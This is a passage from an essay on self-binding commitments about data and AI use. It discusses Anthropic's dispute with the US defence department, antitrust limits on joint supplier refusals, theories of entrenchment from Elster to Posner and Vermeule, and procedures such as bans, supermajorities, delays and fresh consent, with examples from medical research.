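The refusal therefore led to about seven months of work for the department, which still depended during that time on a company it had called a security risk. It is unclear whether the department's new systems are worse. Michael told reporters that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both, but he had led the dispute and was unlikely to say otherwise. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace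 four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government's platform, which didn't allow users to build agents or connect their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of losing Claude.

Anthropic's refusal may have affected OpenAI's contract more than the department's choice of supplier. Scientific American points out that the surveillance limits OpenAI hastily added were the kind Anthropic had wanted. Without a public refusal, few people would have known to ask for them. The effect seems to have faded quickly, since Google reportedly signed looser terms in April.

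The dispute also gave the department a reason to make sure that no later refusal could hurt it as much. Michael called sole reliance on one model a mistake, whatever had happened with Anthropic. Generals and commanders began calling small AI companies, according to Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*. A little arithmetic shows why the number of suppliers matters so much. Suppose each of eight suppliers has a 90% chance of refusing a certain use, and they decide independently. The chance that all eight refuse is

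$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

If each of the eight has only a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse falls to 0.4%. But if only two of the eight have a model good enough for the task, and each has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that both refuse is 81%. One refusal can therefore matter a great deal when only the best models can do the work, even if it would hardly matter for work that an ordinary model can do.

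Refusing can also be expensive, which makes it more believable, but Rosenstock warns that "expensive" signals of good intent may be "incompatible with competitive success". One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But Lee found that Claude's in-app subscription revenue jumped 28% and then 25% on the two days around the announcement. Most defence suppliers have no consumer app to make up for lost contracts. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned in October that the D.C. Circuit's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*.

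To settle this, we would need to know whether the department has since used other companies' models for either of the uses Anthropic forbade. An inspector general with access to classified records could find out, but there is no public evidence either way. The department may have wanted the freedom to use the models in these ways more than it wanted either use.

### Refusing together

If every capable supplier kept the same limit, the department couldn't escape it by switching. Rosenstock describes good practice in AI as a collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies would lose too much by acting alone. Suppliers could try to solve this with an agreement, but the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

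Two Supreme Court cases make a joint refusal risky. In 1978 the court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding. The court rejected the association's argument that cheap engineering could be dangerous, because competition law does not allow the defense that competition itself is harmful. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly stopped representing poor defendants until the city paid them more. Their boycott was illegal even though the customer was a government and the lawyers said defendants would benefit.

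AI developers could answer that they would be giving up revenue, whereas the lawyers wanted higher fees. A court might then weigh the agreement's benefits and harms instead of treating it as automatically illegal. No court appears to have decided such a case, and a company's lawyers would probably advise against becoming the first test case. The Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act, is also part of the same government as the customer that didn't get what it wanted.

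Companies have safer options. They can lobby together for a law, and the courts protect that lobbying even when the law would restrict competition. Each company can also announce its own limit without consulting the others, though it then has no assurance that they will follow. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, protects some voluntary agreements between companies from competition law, but only if the government approves them. That protection might help with a limit the government wanted, such as one on exports, but not with a limit on the government itself.

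### How far may a promise bind those who come later?

Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, gave the standard account of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He defines binding yourself as carrying out one decision now to make it more likely that you will carry out another later. The first decision has to start a causal process in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count. It also has to be easier to carry out than the later decision would have been without it. Ulysses meets these conditions when he has his crew tie him to the mast before their ship reaches the Sirens, and so does a company that deletes its data. A company that publishes a usage policy it can edit has done little more than resolve to behave well, unless the publicity would make the policy hard to change.

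Many writers, including Elster, also described constitutions as a society tying itself to the mast. Elster withdrew much of this in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The historian Jens Arup Seip had argued that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thought this was an exaggeration, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. A majority that writes a constitution may mainly want to bind its opponents.

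His correction fits use commitments well. Singapore's 2021 law bound the police more than the health officials who had run the app. A minister who promises never to share data may have left office by the time sharing becomes tempting. People hardly need to justify binding only themselves, but they need a better defence for binding their successors.

Stephen Holmes defended binding commitments in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) against an old objection, made by Thomas Jefferson among others, that the dead have no right to govern the living. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that every law should expire after 19 years. Holmes replied that rules can create freedom as well as restrict it, much as grammar helps people to speak. A generation that had to agree on voting rules before each decision would get little else done. He also pointed out that one generation can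 protect a later one from the generation in between. Similarly, a limit adopted in 2026 might stop officials in 2035 from releasing records that nobody in 2050 could make secret again.

This defence works best for limits that keep later choices open. A legislature can lift a ban on using old records, but it can't recall records an agency has already shared or restore deleted ones. Holmes's argument therefore supports restricting use more clearly than it supports deletion.

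Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule went further in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), arguing that American law should abandon its traditional rule that one legislature can't stop the next from repealing an ordinary statute by a simple majority. Legislatures already bind their successors by borrowing money, signing contracts and making changes that are hard to undo. Posner and Vermeule saw a statute that required, say, a two-thirds vote for repeal as one more tool, which could encourage people to rely on a policy. People deciding whether to hand over data must likewise decide whether to rely on the policy governing its use.

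John Roberts (a law professor, not the Chief Justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that such statutes would be unconstitutional and would deprive later voters of their say. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport accepted entrenchment only if a law needed as large a majority to pass as to repeal. Otherwise, in a legislature of 100, 51 members could pass a law that takes a two-thirds vote to repeal, and 34 members could then protect it indefinitely. Their condition seems right for commitments about AI and data use, because it reserves the strongest protection for limits with broad support.

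American courts have also found a middle way. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, officials promised favourable accounting rules to healthy institutions that took over failing ones, and Congress then changed the rules. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate the healthy institutions, but the new rules stayed in force.

Jefferson's objection is weaker for data than for most laws, because the people who relied on the promise are often still alive. The person who receives a promise can normally release the promisor from it, and a vote by a later majority is a poor substitute for that person's permission. The objection becomes stronger as the people who relied on the promise die. The US census fits this pattern. The National Archives opens individual forms to the public after 72 years, when historians and families still want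 them but few of the adults who filled them in could be harmed.

### Emergencies and medical research

The usual argument for allowing exceptions to a commitment is that nobody can foresee every emergency. The Covid apps suggest that legislators may overestimate the need for exceptions. Singapore's police, for example, had not used any of those in the 2021 law by April 2022. But that is only one system, and a fuller database would have tempted the police more.

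Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. A majority of members can approve the first extension, but later ones need 60%, and no extension can last longer than three months. This allows a quick response while making it progressively harder to make an exception permanent. A similar rule for data would need an extra safeguard, because an agency would still have its copies when the emergency ended. The law could require the agency to store them separately and delete them unless a court needed them as evidence.

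Medical research is a harder case, since refusing a new use can also lead to deaths. Asking everyone for fresh consent can ruin the research, even though it seems like the fairest solution. A Canadian stroke registry tried it in the early 2000s, when nurses asked patients or their families for permission to use hospital data. Jack Tu and colleagues reported in 2004 that only 39% took part in the first phase and 51% in the second. Among those who took part, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who didn't. Many of the sickest patients had died or left before anyone could ask them, so a study of the volunteers would have made strokes look much less deadly than they are.

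A full ban also has drawbacks. Texas stored blood spots taken from newborns to test for rare diseases, and allowed some research on them without asking parents. After parents sued, the state agreed in 2009 to destroy more than five million samples. It kept no way to ask parents whether researchers could use their children's samples, though some might have gladly agreed.

Researchers shouldn't decide alone that a new use is harmless. Members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood in the early 1990s for what they understood to be diabetes research. Scientists also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry, and the ancestry work contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 Arizona State University agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples.

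US research rules usually leave such decisions to an ethics board. It can waive consent if, among other conditions, a study poses minimal risk and couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. The board would probably approve a study of stroke deaths in old hospital records. A plan to sell the same records to an insurer wouldn't be research, so the waiver wouldn't apply. Many of these boards belong to the universities whose studies they review, so they have some of the problems of a company's own ethics panel.

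### Bans, supermajorities, delays and fresh consent

Each of these procedures leaves some way to change a promise, even if the only way past a ban is to repeal it.

| Procedure | What the promisor must do | Effect on quiet revision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Repeal the ban openly | Strong, if the ban overrides other laws | Blocks good uses along with bad ones |
| Supermajority | Win, say, two-thirds of the votes | Strong, if the vote is public | A minority can keep an outdated limit |
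| Delay | Announce the change and wait | Strong, if the notice quotes the old text | Doesn't prevent the change |
| Fresh consent | Ask each person | Strong for old data | Low response, and samples that mislead |

In the earlier inequality, a ban or a supermajority requirement raises the effort of making a change ($K$), and a delay raises the chance that someone notices in time ($p$). Requiring fresh consent lowers the gain ($V$), because the promisor can't use the data of people who refuse or never answer.

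Requiring a supermajority to change a commitment does little to protect it if whoever made the commitment chooses the voters. Two-thirds of a legislature usually includes some of the government's opponents, but two-thirds of a company's board may owe their seats to its founders. A company would find it harder to manipulate a rule that requires fresh consent or gives an outsider a veto.

A delay can have a large effect if people can withdraw before it ends. In May 2021 the English health service announced that it would copy patients' records from family doctors into a central database for planning and research, and gave people about six weeks to opt out. More than a million did so in June alone. The government postponed the collection, then dropped the start date. The reaction was much stronger than Singapore's, probably because patients heard in advance and could refuse without losing any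 care. But the national opt-out they used also covers other research, so researchers lost data unrelated to the new plan.

None of the four procedures works if whoever made the promise can call a change an interpretation, as the IRS did when it decided that the tax code allowed it to share addresses with immigration officers. An agency or company that once refused a use and now thinks its promise allows it should therefore have to follow the same procedure as for rewriting the promise.
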